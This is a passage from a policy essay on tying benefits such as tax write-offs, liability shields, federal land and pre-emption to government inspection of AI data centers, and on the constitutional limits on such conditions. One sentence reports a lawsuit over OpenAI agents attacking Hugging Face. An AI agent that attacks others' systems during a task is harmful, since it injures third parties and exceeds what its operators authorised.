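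FERC commissioner Judy Chang has supported something closer to supervision. According to Utility Dive, she thinks large data centers should register with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which would subject them to the reliability standards that NERC writes and enforces under FERC's oversight. Companies registered with NERC already face audits and fines without getting any special privilege, so this would be another case of continuing oversight based on possible harm to others.

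A large training run can make thousands of chips start and stop together, and the resulting swings in demand can disturb the grid. A grid operator therefore has a good reason to ask for detailed power readings and advance notice of unusual workloads. The same readings could also help a compute supervisor notice an unreported training run, though they would not identify the customer or reveal what the model could do.

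Anything beyond that would be a new purpose for the grid's regulators. Utility engineers have no special knowledge of stolen model weights, and courts may ask how closely an inspection relates to the benefit it accompanies. FERC is also busy. *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* (McCarthy 2026) finds that the commission's main question is how to prioritize the work the new law has given it. If Congress wanted to use the grid as leverage, it would do better to have a separate agency inspect the data centers and tell FERC which ones had passed.

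### Federal land

The government has more control when it owns the site. As landlord, it can require inspections in the lease, set a fixed term and refuse to renew. President Biden planned something like this in January 2025, when he directed the Defense and Energy Departments in Executive Order 14141 to make federal sites available for AI data centers. The companies would have had to pay for their own power, meet security standards and help the government evaluate the national security risks of models developed there.

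Of the benefits considered so far, this came closest to a charter bargain inside the United States. The government would have supplied something valuable, and the conditions included AI safety from the start. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and issued another to speed up federal permits for data centers. That month the Energy Department chose four sites for AI projects, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. The department could still negotiate inspections into individual leases, though a company could compare those terms with a private landowner's offer.

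Federal land is attractive partly because local zoning usually has less force there, and that advantage is growing. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in September that local governments were proposing new moratoriums on data centers almost daily, and that a growing number of governors were also restricting the centers. The magazine cited a 1996 law in which Congress overrode some local zoning to help the telecommunications industry. Congress could do the same for data centers that admit inspectors, and no private landowner could match that offer.

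But leased sites would still need power, often from a local utility under state rules. Lenders would hesitate to finance a $50 billion project if a new administration could end the lease at will. They would want the right to fix any breach or bring in another operator before any eviction, and each protection would weaken the threat of eviction. Federal sites could hold only some of the country's data centers, so a company that wanted to avoid inspectors could build elsewhere.

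### Favors for an unpopular industry

Overriding local zoning would also anger many voters. Reason cites surveys in which large majorities oppose data centers in their own communities and more people would rather live next to a steel mill than a data center. Datoc and Green (2026) report in *House bill would shield consumers from energy costs tied to data centers* that candidates from both parties have faced anger over electricity bills. A law that gave inspected data centers priority would be easy for opponents to campaign against.

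Some Democrats want to do the reverse. The Power for the People Act would put data centers in a separate queue and let grid operators delay or refuse any that threatened reliability or affordable power. Rep. Tonko's office says in its *Section by Section for Power for the People Act* that the arrangement "is not a fast track for data centers". Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so proposals like this may get more attention.

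Public hostility to data centers could help a bargain as well as hurt it. BAAJA was a major boost for the industry, and one environmental campaigner called it "a massive giveaway", yet it passed partly because supporters could tell voters that data centers would pay their own way. The White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026) put household bills in its headline. Voters who dislike favors to data centers may dislike them less if the companies have to accept inspections in return. But inspections are harder to sell than lower bills, because everyone gets a bill and fewer people worry about whether an inspector has counted the chips.

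### Tax write-offs

Congress could avoid appearing to grant operators a new favor by attaching conditions to a tax benefit they already have. Bonus depreciation usually lets businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment, including AI chips, in the year they start using it, instead of over about six tax years. The total deduction is the same either way, but an earlier tax saving is worth more.

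A profitable company that buys $1 billion of chips and pays the 21 percent federal tax rate saves $210 million in tax, whether it deducts the cost at once or gradually. At a 10 percent discount rate, deducting it at once is worth about $31 million more. For a one-gigawatt site with $30 billion of chips, the gain would be about $940 million, more than twice the assumed cost of 15 years of supervision. The company would get a similar benefit each time it replaced the chips.

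Under Senator Warner's S.5054, AI data centers would generally lose this bonus depreciation unless they earned one of the two highest ratings under LEED, a private certification program for green buildings, or met an equivalent standard. King & Spalding point out that a facility would count as an AI data center if at least 20 percent of it were used for AI, but that the bill does not explain how to measure that share. The result could differ depending on whether a company measured floor space, electricity or computing time.

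The bill's disclosure rules are separate from the tax break. Every data center with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts would have to report annually, whether or not it wanted the write-off, and the government would publish the reports. Confidentiality clauses in contracts could not block the required disclosures. The penalty could be up to $50,000 a day for a careless failure to report and up to $100,000 a day for a knowing one. Warner used the tax break to encourage greener buildings and a legal requirement to get information. That division makes sense if the information is as simple as water and electricity use.

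Congress could replace the green-building certificate with a certificate from a compute supervisor. The low-income housing tax credit is a precedent for continuing inspection. Developers claim the credit over ten years and must keep the housing affordable for at least fifteen. State agencies inspect the buildings and tenants' files periodically and report violations to the Internal Revenue Service, which can take back part of the credit. A similar rule for chips would let the government recover some of the tax benefit if an operator stopped admitting examiners.

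The write-off has advantages over a power connection. The federal government controls it completely, it applies in Texas as well as Virginia, and operators need it again with every generation of chips. Officials could withdraw it without turning off any machines. Congress would not have to spend anything new, since operators that refused inspection would pay more tax.

The main objection is that operators already have the write-off, so they would see the change as a penalty. The change would also have less effect on companies with no taxable profit, which could include some fast-growing AI developers. Since one company may own the chips while another runs them, Congress would have to make the owner's deduction depend on the operator's cooperation. Like S.5061, the bill is unlikely to pass before this Congress ends, though King & Spalding expects its subjects may come up again in 2027.

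## Could protection from lawsuits, antitrust law or state law be the benefit?

Like a tax write-off, legal protection would reach data centers in every state, and Congress could grant it without spending anything at first. But broad protection from lawsuits would mostly benefit model developers, because a company that only rents out chips probably faces little liability for what its customers do. The Trump administration has also refused to exempt AI companies from liability. A narrow protection for operators that report suspicious customers would be easier to defend and would fit better with supervision.

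### Five kinds of protection

Suppose thieves copy a model from a data center and use it to do $5 billion of damage, and a jury would find the operator's security careless. What happens to the victims' claims depends on which protection the operator has.

| Protection | Effect on the $5 billion claim |
|---|---|
| Liability cap of $1 billion | The operator pays $1 billion, and the victims need another source for the rest |
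| Safe harbor | The operator pays nothing if it met the law's conditions |
| Presumption of reasonable care | The operator pays in full, but only if the victims overcome the presumption |
| Antitrust waiver | None, since it only lets the operator cooperate with rivals |
| Pre-emption | Depends on which state laws Congress displaces |

In most injury suits the victims already have to prove carelessness, so a presumption of reasonable care helps a company only if it makes courts demand stronger proof. A safe harbor gives more protection, because it covers a company that met the conditions even if a jury thinks the company should have done more.

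Injury suits mostly arise under state law, so a federal cap or safe harbor would pre-empt state law too. Congress can also displace state safety rules while still allowing injury suits.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Nuclear power is the main American precedent. In the 1950s utilities were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only part of the risk. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what plant owners must pay and arranges most of the money in advance. The sums below are from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and apply to large reactors, which currently include all commercial reactors.

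| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The site's insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 covered reactors | About $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No set amount |

Owners must buy as much insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. In 2025 this insurance cost an average of about $1.5 million per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

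The owners pay nothing into the industry pool until an accident does more than $500 million of damage. Then each owner owes an equal share of the excess for every reactor it has, up to $158 million per reactor, even if its own plants had nothing to do with the accident. American Nuclear Insurers, which administers the pool, notes that the industry funds it entirely. An owner pays at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The NRC can ask Congress to advance the money and recover it from the owners later.

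A surcharge of up to 5 percent brings the cap to about $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to review any accident that does more damage than that and to take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public, but it has not set money aside.

The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, makes the insurance a condition of a reactor's federal license. After a severe release of radiation, owners must also waive most of the legal defenses that could let them avoid paying, so victims generally do not have to prove carelessness. Price-Anderson limits owners' total liability, but by removing defenses it does the opposite of a safe harbor, which gives a company an additional one.

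Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a nuclear plant also assumes liability for everyone involved in an accident, including a supplier whose faulty pump caused it. A compute operator that hosts someone else's model is more like the supplier than the plant owner. If Congress copied Price-Anderson for AI and put the liability on developers, operators might get protection without doing anything in return.

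Congress created the cap to attract investors, not to persuade plants to admit inspectors. Under a 1954 law, companies already needed a federal license to run a reactor. The largest AI companies hardly need help attracting investors.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the Price-Anderson Act an unjustified subsidy because it lowers the nuclear industry's insurance costs and leaves the public with the cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion.

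The size of the subsidy depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose an accident at one reactor would do $100 billion of damage, about $84 billion above the cap. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, the cap saves the owner about $840,000 a year in expected damages. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it saves $8.4 million. There have been too few serious accidents to know which probability is closer, and AI has even less of a record.

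Supporters reply that victims can count on the money and would get it sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers had money available by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave. They paid evacuated families' living expenses and more than 600 claims for lost wages. In all, the insurers paid about $71 million, though the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. The system has worked well for small claims, but it is untested on large ones because no accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance.

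Unlike a cap alone, the pool also gives owners a reason to watch one another, since each could owe up to $165.9 million per reactor for someone else's mistake. That probably strengthened the industry's support for its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1978, after people living near planned reactors in the Carolinas challenged it. The Court thought guaranteed funds, the waiver of defenses and Congress's promise to act were a fair substitute for ordinary lawsuits. A cap on AI liability that offered victims nothing in return would be harder to defend on those grounds.

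### Safe harbors and insurance for AI

Most recent AI proposals offer legal protection in exchange for certification or disclosure, without government examiners. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, resembled Ball's proposed private certification scheme. The state attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have helped the developer show that it had taken reasonable care. The bill stalled in 2025.

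SB 813 would have created a benefit that officials could still withdraw after granting it, because a developer would need a valid certificate for as long as it offered the model. But developers would choose and pay the certifiers, who might compete for their business by requiring less of them. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a lax certifier, but would first have to notice the problem, which might happen only after an accident.

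The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025, covers a narrower set of cases. It would protect developers when doctors, lawyers and other professionals make mistakes while using AI tools. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and update information about how the model works and where it fails, but would not have to admit outside inspectors. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Congress has not passed the bill.

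Insurance could bring in inspectors without protecting anyone from lawsuits. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose that frontier AI companies set up a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's accidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage AI risk, and that most lawsuits end in settlements that lawyers draft without an expert investigation.

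A mutual insurer spreads losses among the companies best able to recognize poor practice. If five members share losses equally and one causes $10 billion of insured damage, the other four pay $8 billion of it. Members would therefore want to inspect one another before any damage occurs. The member at fault pays only $2 billion, so without inspections the arrangement would encourage carelessness.

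In the nuclear industry, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by utilities, inspects its members' plants and requires them to belong to the industry's inspection body. Plant owners need its insurance to keep their licenses, because it is the only provider of the on-site property coverage that the NRC requires, at least $1.06 billion per site. An AI developer, by contrast, could leave a voluntary mutual if its inspectors became too demanding, much as investment banks could leave the SEC's program.

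Operators would have some reason to join an AI mutual if insurance became hard to buy elsewhere. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. The government would have no control over this benefit, however, unless it helped pay for the insurance or made it compulsory.

### The bargaining of 2026

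In July 2026 the largest AI companies and the administration seemed close to a deal. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. He based it on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for stockbrokers. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea.

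Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The report, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), described a regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan would have given the companies more predictability, since a regulator with known procedures might spare them surprises like the government's June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Both companies thought those restrictions were excessive for the problems officials had found.

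This was a bargain of sorts, since the companies would accept oversight to escape treatment they liked even less. It needed no liability shield, but it depended on officials remaining willing to act unpredictably toward companies outside it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* supports the general idea but warns that a body funded by the companies it tests could repeat the failures of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. The body would also hold secrets from every leading laboratory, so foreign spies would target it. The article recommends that safety standards be written only with money from outside the industry, while companies help pay for shared testing equipment.

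A FINRA for AI could also face constitutional challenges. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier sees a serious argument for delegating oversight to private experts, but cautions that supporters may underestimate the constitutional barriers and the past failures of self-regulation. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC reviewed the decision. An AI regulator that could block a model on its own authority would be open to a similar challenge.

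On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The same day, Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that AI labs would get no liability exemption. He said the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate," according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026).

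Bessent repeated the point on CNBC six days later, saying that the laboratories had warned of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a liability shield (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). "They can slow down any time they want to," he added. The best-known public proposals, from Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had emphasized testing, shared standards and coordination. Bessent attributed the request to the laboratories as a group, so it is hard to tell how much legal protection any particular company wanted.

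Bessent evidently did not think companies should get protection from lawsuits in exchange for submitting to the regulator. His position is important because he had helped design it.

The federal version then stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a report in The Information that the three companies decided to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors. The reports did not explain how it would enforce the standards.

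Without a government role, the Standards Authority would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. Stockbrokers generally have to join FINRA to deal with the public, so expulsion can end a business, but an AI company could leave the Standards Authority and keep selling its models. The proposed standards also apply to models, not data centers, although Google is both a developer and a major compute operator.

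The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29 did not change their liability either, since that would have required legislation. After the meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson called earlier congressional proposals on AI obsolete and said consensus was elusive, Duball reports. By early December, the administration had not publicly reversed Bessent's refusal.

### Cooperation between competitors

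The labs also have reason to want relief from antitrust law. If the largest labs agreed to delay powerful new models, customers could argue that competitors had conspired to limit supply. The labs might have good safety reasons, but courts have been skeptical of that defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that price competition would make buildings less safe.

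In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether such agreements needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission. A company can already describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. Two of the experts suggested using this process for AI. One wanted prompt replies, and said industries had a long history of using safety as cover for standards that suppressed competition. The other had doubts about how well today's agencies would handle the requests.

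FINRA has some antitrust protection that the Standards Authority would lack, because courts have limited antitrust suits over conduct that the SEC closely supervises. A private body without federal oversight would need to be careful about telling its members to slow down. The government could therefore plausibly offer antitrust protection in return for supervision, and officials would have good reason to watch any agreement they had protected.

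For compute operators, the useful exemption is much smaller. Operators could compare records to detect a training run that a customer has split among them, but rivals that exchange customer information or jointly refuse to serve someone may risk an antitrust suit.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The USA PATRIOT Act protects banks from lawsuits when they share information about suspected money laundering with one another, provided they have notified the Treasury. Congress could offer compute operators similar protection if they let a supervisor check what they share. The protection would not be worth much money, but operators would have to accept little beyond that check to get it.

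### Three years without state rules

AI companies have pressed harder for pre-emption of state law, because state laws can differ and change every year. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use models.

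Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an explanatory document from Trahan's office listed some of the laws the draft would affect, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would also replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal requirements, though state attorneys general could enforce those requirements.

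In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plans would have to cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

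Critics thought the draft would take too much power from states. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned a minimum standard into a maximum and prevented states from responding to new harms. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed pre-emption.

The three-year limit partly answers them. If Congress disliked how companies had behaved, it could let the pre-emption expire, and states could regulate again. Companies would therefore have some reason to cooperate, but only as an industry, because a careful developer would also lose the benefit if Congress let it expire over another developer's conduct.

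In July, Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced a separate bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would set national standards for audits, accident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

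Pre-emption of this type would do little for compute operators, which worry more about local zoning and electricity terms than about state rules on developing models. It would also benefit every company, whether or not it admitted inspectors. Banking offers a better design, because a national bank that gave up its federal charter would lose the right to lend across the country at its home state's interest rates. Congress could similarly exempt only supervised operators from future state rules on data center security or customer checks. Few such rules exist now, so the exemption would mainly protect operators from laws that states may never pass.

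### What a compute operator could be sued for

A compute operator's liability for harm depends mostly on what it did and knew. No American court appears to have settled how much an operator owes strangers injured by a customer's model, so the answer has to come from older cases about other services.

Courts rarely make a company pay for a customer's crime just because the customer used its service. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a terrorist attack victim sued social media companies that members of the Islamic State had used. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else and had not knowingly helped with the attack. The case concerned a federal anti-terrorism law, so it does not control injury suits under state law. But an operator that unknowingly rented chips to a criminal would probably make the same argument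 and might well win.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act may help too. It generally protects online services from liability for publishing what their users say. Courts have not settled whether it also protects a developer from liability for its model's output. An operator has a better argument for protection because it hosts a model that another company made. Section 230 would be less useful against a claim that the operator allowed a hacking attack, since such a claim need not involve publishing anything.

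Operators are more exposed to lawsuits when they make the mistake themselves. If an operator's poor security let thieves steal a model, the developer could sue the operator, though cloud contracts usually limit how much a customer can recover. Strangers harmed by the stolen model have no contract limiting their claims, but they would have to show that the operator owed them a duty of care and could have foreseen the harm. Many courts also refuse to compensate people who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage.

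An operator that trains its own models also faces a developer's risks. Anthropic, which is mainly a developer, warned investors in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims." Duball also describes a class action against OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI violated California's computer-fraud law and that the agents' autonomy does not excuse it from liability. If courts accept that argument, a safe harbor will be worth more to developers.

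A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows the difference. Assume that an accident would do $20 billion of damage, and that a court would then hold the developer liable half the time but the operator only 2 percent of the time.

| Chance of an accident each year | Developer's expected cost | Operator's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 million a year | $4 million a year |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million a year | $0.4 million a year |

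On the earlier figures, supervision of a large site might cost $50 million a year. A developer that thought accidents fairly likely might accept that cost in exchange for immunity, but an operator would not unless it feared bankruptcy or expected courts to become much tougher. Companies can also put each data center in a subsidiary, and courts seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. A liability cap higher than the subsidiary's assets would then add almost no protection.

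But supervision could increase an operator's liability. An operator that examines workloads for signs of a dangerous training run will know more about its customers, and a victim could argue that it ignored a warning. If it shuts off a customer on suspicion alone, the customer might sue for breach of contract. An operator worried about both kinds of lawsuit might prefer to know as little as possible.

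To combat money laundering, federal law requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from customers' lawsuits over the reports. Congress could give compute operators similar protection when they report suspicious workloads or suspend workloads at a supervisor's request. It could also provide that a report alone does not prove the operator was careless. This protection would be worth more to a supervised operator than to an unsupervised one, whereas a general liability cap is worth about the same to both.

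### The case for keeping ordinary law

The law professor Zephyr Teachout argues against special legal treatment in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), and objects to the combination of antitrust immunity, pre-emption and a regulator that handles only AI. Teachout thinks that technology companies learned from Section 230 to expect their own rules, and that immunity from existing law could be worth trillions of dollars to them.

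Teachout mainly argues that liability prevents harm before anyone sues. Investors avoid products that could lead to ruinous claims, and securities law requires companies to disclose such risks when they sell shares. Lawsuits over unsafe cars led to safer designs, and lawsuits against drugmakers uncovered dangers that regulators had missed. If AI companies could collude, careful ones would also have less reason to distinguish themselves from careless ones.

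The argument works best for harms that are familiar enough to price and small enough for a company to pay. A company worth $100 billion has no more financial reason to avoid causing $200 billion of damage than $100 billion, because it cannot lose more than it has. Investors have so far financed AI companies generously despite the companies' public warnings about catastrophe. Trout, Kvist and Dattani are also right that settlements often conceal what went wrong, though the mutual insurer they propose could work alongside lawsuits.

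Moral hazard is a more direct problem, since a company that no longer pays for the damage it causes has less reason to prevent it. Supporters can answer that examiners would replace some of the lost incentive, as they do in banking, but bank examiners spent years mishandling problems at the banks that failed in 2023. If compute examiners made the same mistake under a complete safe harbor, nobody would have a financial reason to catch it. A safe harbor that excluded recklessness would preserve part of that incentive.

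A cap on liability would leave some victims uncompensated unless someone else paid. Congress could require operators to carry insurance and commit money to a shared pool, as it did for nuclear plants, but there are far fewer large AI companies than reactors. Ten operators that each promised $1 billion could provide $10 billion, and the same event might damage all ten. Victims of an AI-assisted attack may also never learn which model the attacker used or who hosted it, whereas victims of a nuclear accident usually know which plant caused it.

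Teachout's last concern is that one federal regulator is easier to capture than fifty state attorneys general and thousands of private plaintiffs. This concern is hard to dismiss after 2025 and 2026, when the administration quickly cut back both bank supervision and the CFPB's examinations. If Congress pre-empted state law and barred private suits in exchange for federal supervision of AI, a later administration could withdraw the examiners and leave the immunity in place.

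Protection for reporting avoids most of these problems. An operator would still have to pay strangers it had carelessly injured, and states could still enforce their own laws. The protection would mainly hurt customers whom an operator wrongly reported or cut off, because they could no longer sue it. Congress could give them a quick appeal to the supervisor and keep the operator liable for reports it knew were false.

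## On what terms could a benefit be tied to inspection, and would operators accept?

In exchange for any benefit, the government would be asking operators to give up some privacy and some control over their trade secrets. The Constitution limits when the government can require someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, and a demand that exceeds those limits is called an unconstitutional condition. Congress could probably stay within the limits by choosing its terms carefully, but it would be harder to design terms that attract the operators most in need of supervision.

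### When a condition goes too far

The government generally may not use a benefit to get what the Constitution forbids it to demand outright. For example, Congress offered money to groups fighting HIV abroad only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. In a 2013 free speech case, the Supreme Court held that Congress could decide what its money paid for but could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the program.

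The most detailed tests come from disputes over building permits. In *Nollan* (1987), a California agency would let a couple build a larger beach house only if they let the public walk across their beachfront. The agency mainly worried that the house would block the view from the road, and the Court saw no real connection between that and a path along the sand. It held that a permit condition must have an "essential nexus", or close connection, to the reason for requiring a permit.

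In *Dolan* (1994) the Court added a second test, "rough proportionality". An Oregon city would let a store owner expand only in return for land for drainage and a bicycle path. Both demands were related to the effects of a bigger store, but the city had not shown that those effects justified taking so much. In *Koontz* (2013) the Court applied both tests to demands for money.

In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), the Court extended them to conditions written by legislatures. A California man had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee to put a small prefabricated house on his land. Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave the example of a planning commission that refuses a building permit unless the owner hosts its annual holiday party. The owner might well agree, but the commission would be using its power over permits to extort something unrelated.

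The nexus and proportionality tests have mostly applied to land use, but the Court used them more broadly in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had given union organizers the right to enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held that this was a taking of property, for which the government must pay. According to Courthouse News, Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished the organizers' access from ordinary health and safety inspections because it was unrelated to any benefit to the farms or risk to the public.

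Justice Stephen Breyer worried in dissent that the ruling would endanger inspections of everything from food to preschools. The majority answered, according to Lewis & Clark Law School, that the government may make access a condition of a permit, license or registration. Roberts thought reasonable safety inspections would easily pass both tests. This helps a compute supervisor, provided the inspections concern a danger that the permit or benefit also involves.

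Neither test matters if the government could make the same demand without offering anything, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor stressed in *Sheetz*. Congress could probably require quarterly chip reports outright, so it could also attach them to almost any benefit. The tests matter for the additional access that a bargain is supposed to secure, such as the ability to ask open-ended questions about a company's affairs.

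Courts treat consent to a search in a similar way. New York once required welfare recipients to accept home visits from caseworkers, and in *Wyman v. James* (1971) the Supreme Court let the state end a mother's benefits when she refused. The Court reasoned that the visits were reasonable and that she lost only the benefit by refusing. But in 2013 a federal appeals court blocked a Florida rule that made all applicants for a welfare program take drug tests. The court said that signing a consent form did not make an unreasonable search lawful. A compute operator could therefore agree to inspections and still challenge one that went far beyond the program's purpose.

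*Sheetz* did not decide whether a fee set by formula for a whole class of buildings must be justified for each property. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by two colleagues, emphasized that the Court had not ruled out such fees if the formula is reasonable. Justice Neil Gorsuch saw no reason to treat a class differently from a single property. If courts applied Gorsuch's view to a standard inspection program, a supervisor might have to justify the burden on each data center. Examiners could do that for a few dozen large sites, but not easily for thousands of small ones.

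### Pesticides, raisins and cigarettes

Trade secrets are a separate problem, because an examiner may learn how an operator schedules its chips or whom it serves, which rivals would pay to know. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies had to submit health, safety and environmental data to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency, and they couldn't sell it without registration. The agency could publish much of the data and, after ten years, use it to judge rivals' applications without the company's permission.

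The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto that trade secrets are property, then divided the company's data by date:

- From October 1978 onward, Monsanto knew the terms when it submitted its data. The terms were rationally related to a legitimate government interest, so publishing the data was not a taking.
- Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law had promised to keep trade secrets confidential. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
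- Before October 1972, the law had promised nothing, so Monsanto had no reasonable basis for expecting confidentiality.

Monsanto could not stop the agency from using the data, but it could sue for compensation afterward. The same reasoning would apply to a compute program. Congress could set fairly demanding terms if operators knew them in advance. But if Congress promised confidentiality to persuade operators to join, and a later Congress published their records, taxpayers might owe the operators a great deal of money.

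The government relied on *Monsanto* in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) and lost. To support raisin prices, the department required growers to hand over part of their crop in some years. It demanded 47 percent one year and 30 percent the next. The Horne family refused, and the department fined them the market value of the missing raisins, about $484,000, plus a penalty. The government argued that the growers had chosen to enter the raisin market and so had accepted its terms.

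The U.S. Supreme Court replied that selling one's own crop is a basic and familiar use of property. The case summary *Takings Clause* quotes the Court as saying that selling produce is "not a special governmental benefit that the Government may hold hostage". Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that earlier decisions let the government require companies to give up some property rights to enter a regulated market.

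Massachusetts required cigarette makers to report the additives in each brand, by weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if that might improve public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit ruled that this was an unconstitutional taking of trade secrets. Massachusetts had compared its law to the one in *Monsanto*, arguing that disclosure was a condition of selling cigarettes in the state. The lead opinion rejected the comparison, but the judges in the majority gave different reasons for their decision. The law failed even though cigarettes are dangerous and heavily regulated.

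A demand for property can also be unconstitutional if the government offers no benefit in return. Federal law required publishers to give the Library of Congress copies of their books or pay fines. A small Virginia publisher objected, and in *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Merrick Garland* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that the demand was a taking because publishers had copyright whether or not they handed over the books. The Congressional Research Service's *D.C. Circuit Finds Mandatory Copyright Deposit Requirement an Unconstitutional Taking* discusses the case alongside *Monsanto* and *Horne*. Congress might have kept the requirement by making copyright depend on the deposit. Inspectors who only look at records take less than the Library did, but a compute law that made operators hand over valuable hardware or software would face the same objection.

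### Publication and confidential access

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the trade-secret argument in December 2025, when it sued over California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. A judge refused to block the law in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had written about hypothetical companies instead of identifying anything distinctive about its own data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI argued its appeal on November 18 and that the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision ten days later.

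Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that the law is easier to attack because it requires companies to publish information about their training data and covers models released before it passed. Other AI laws reduce the risk of a challenge by having companies send sensitive information to regulators instead, or by letting companies redact it. OpenAI and Anthropic posted general summaries without suing, which makes it harder for xAI to show that the law requires companies to reveal valuable secrets.

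A compute supervisor would have less reason to publish what it learned. In *Monsanto* the harm came from public disclosure and use by competitors, since a secret loses its value once rivals have it. An examiner who reads a chip inventory and keeps it confidential leaves the operator's advantage largely intact. Bank-style secrecy would therefore reduce the risk that a court would find a taking of property, but it would also make the examiners harder to judge.

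### Is permission to run a data center a benefit?

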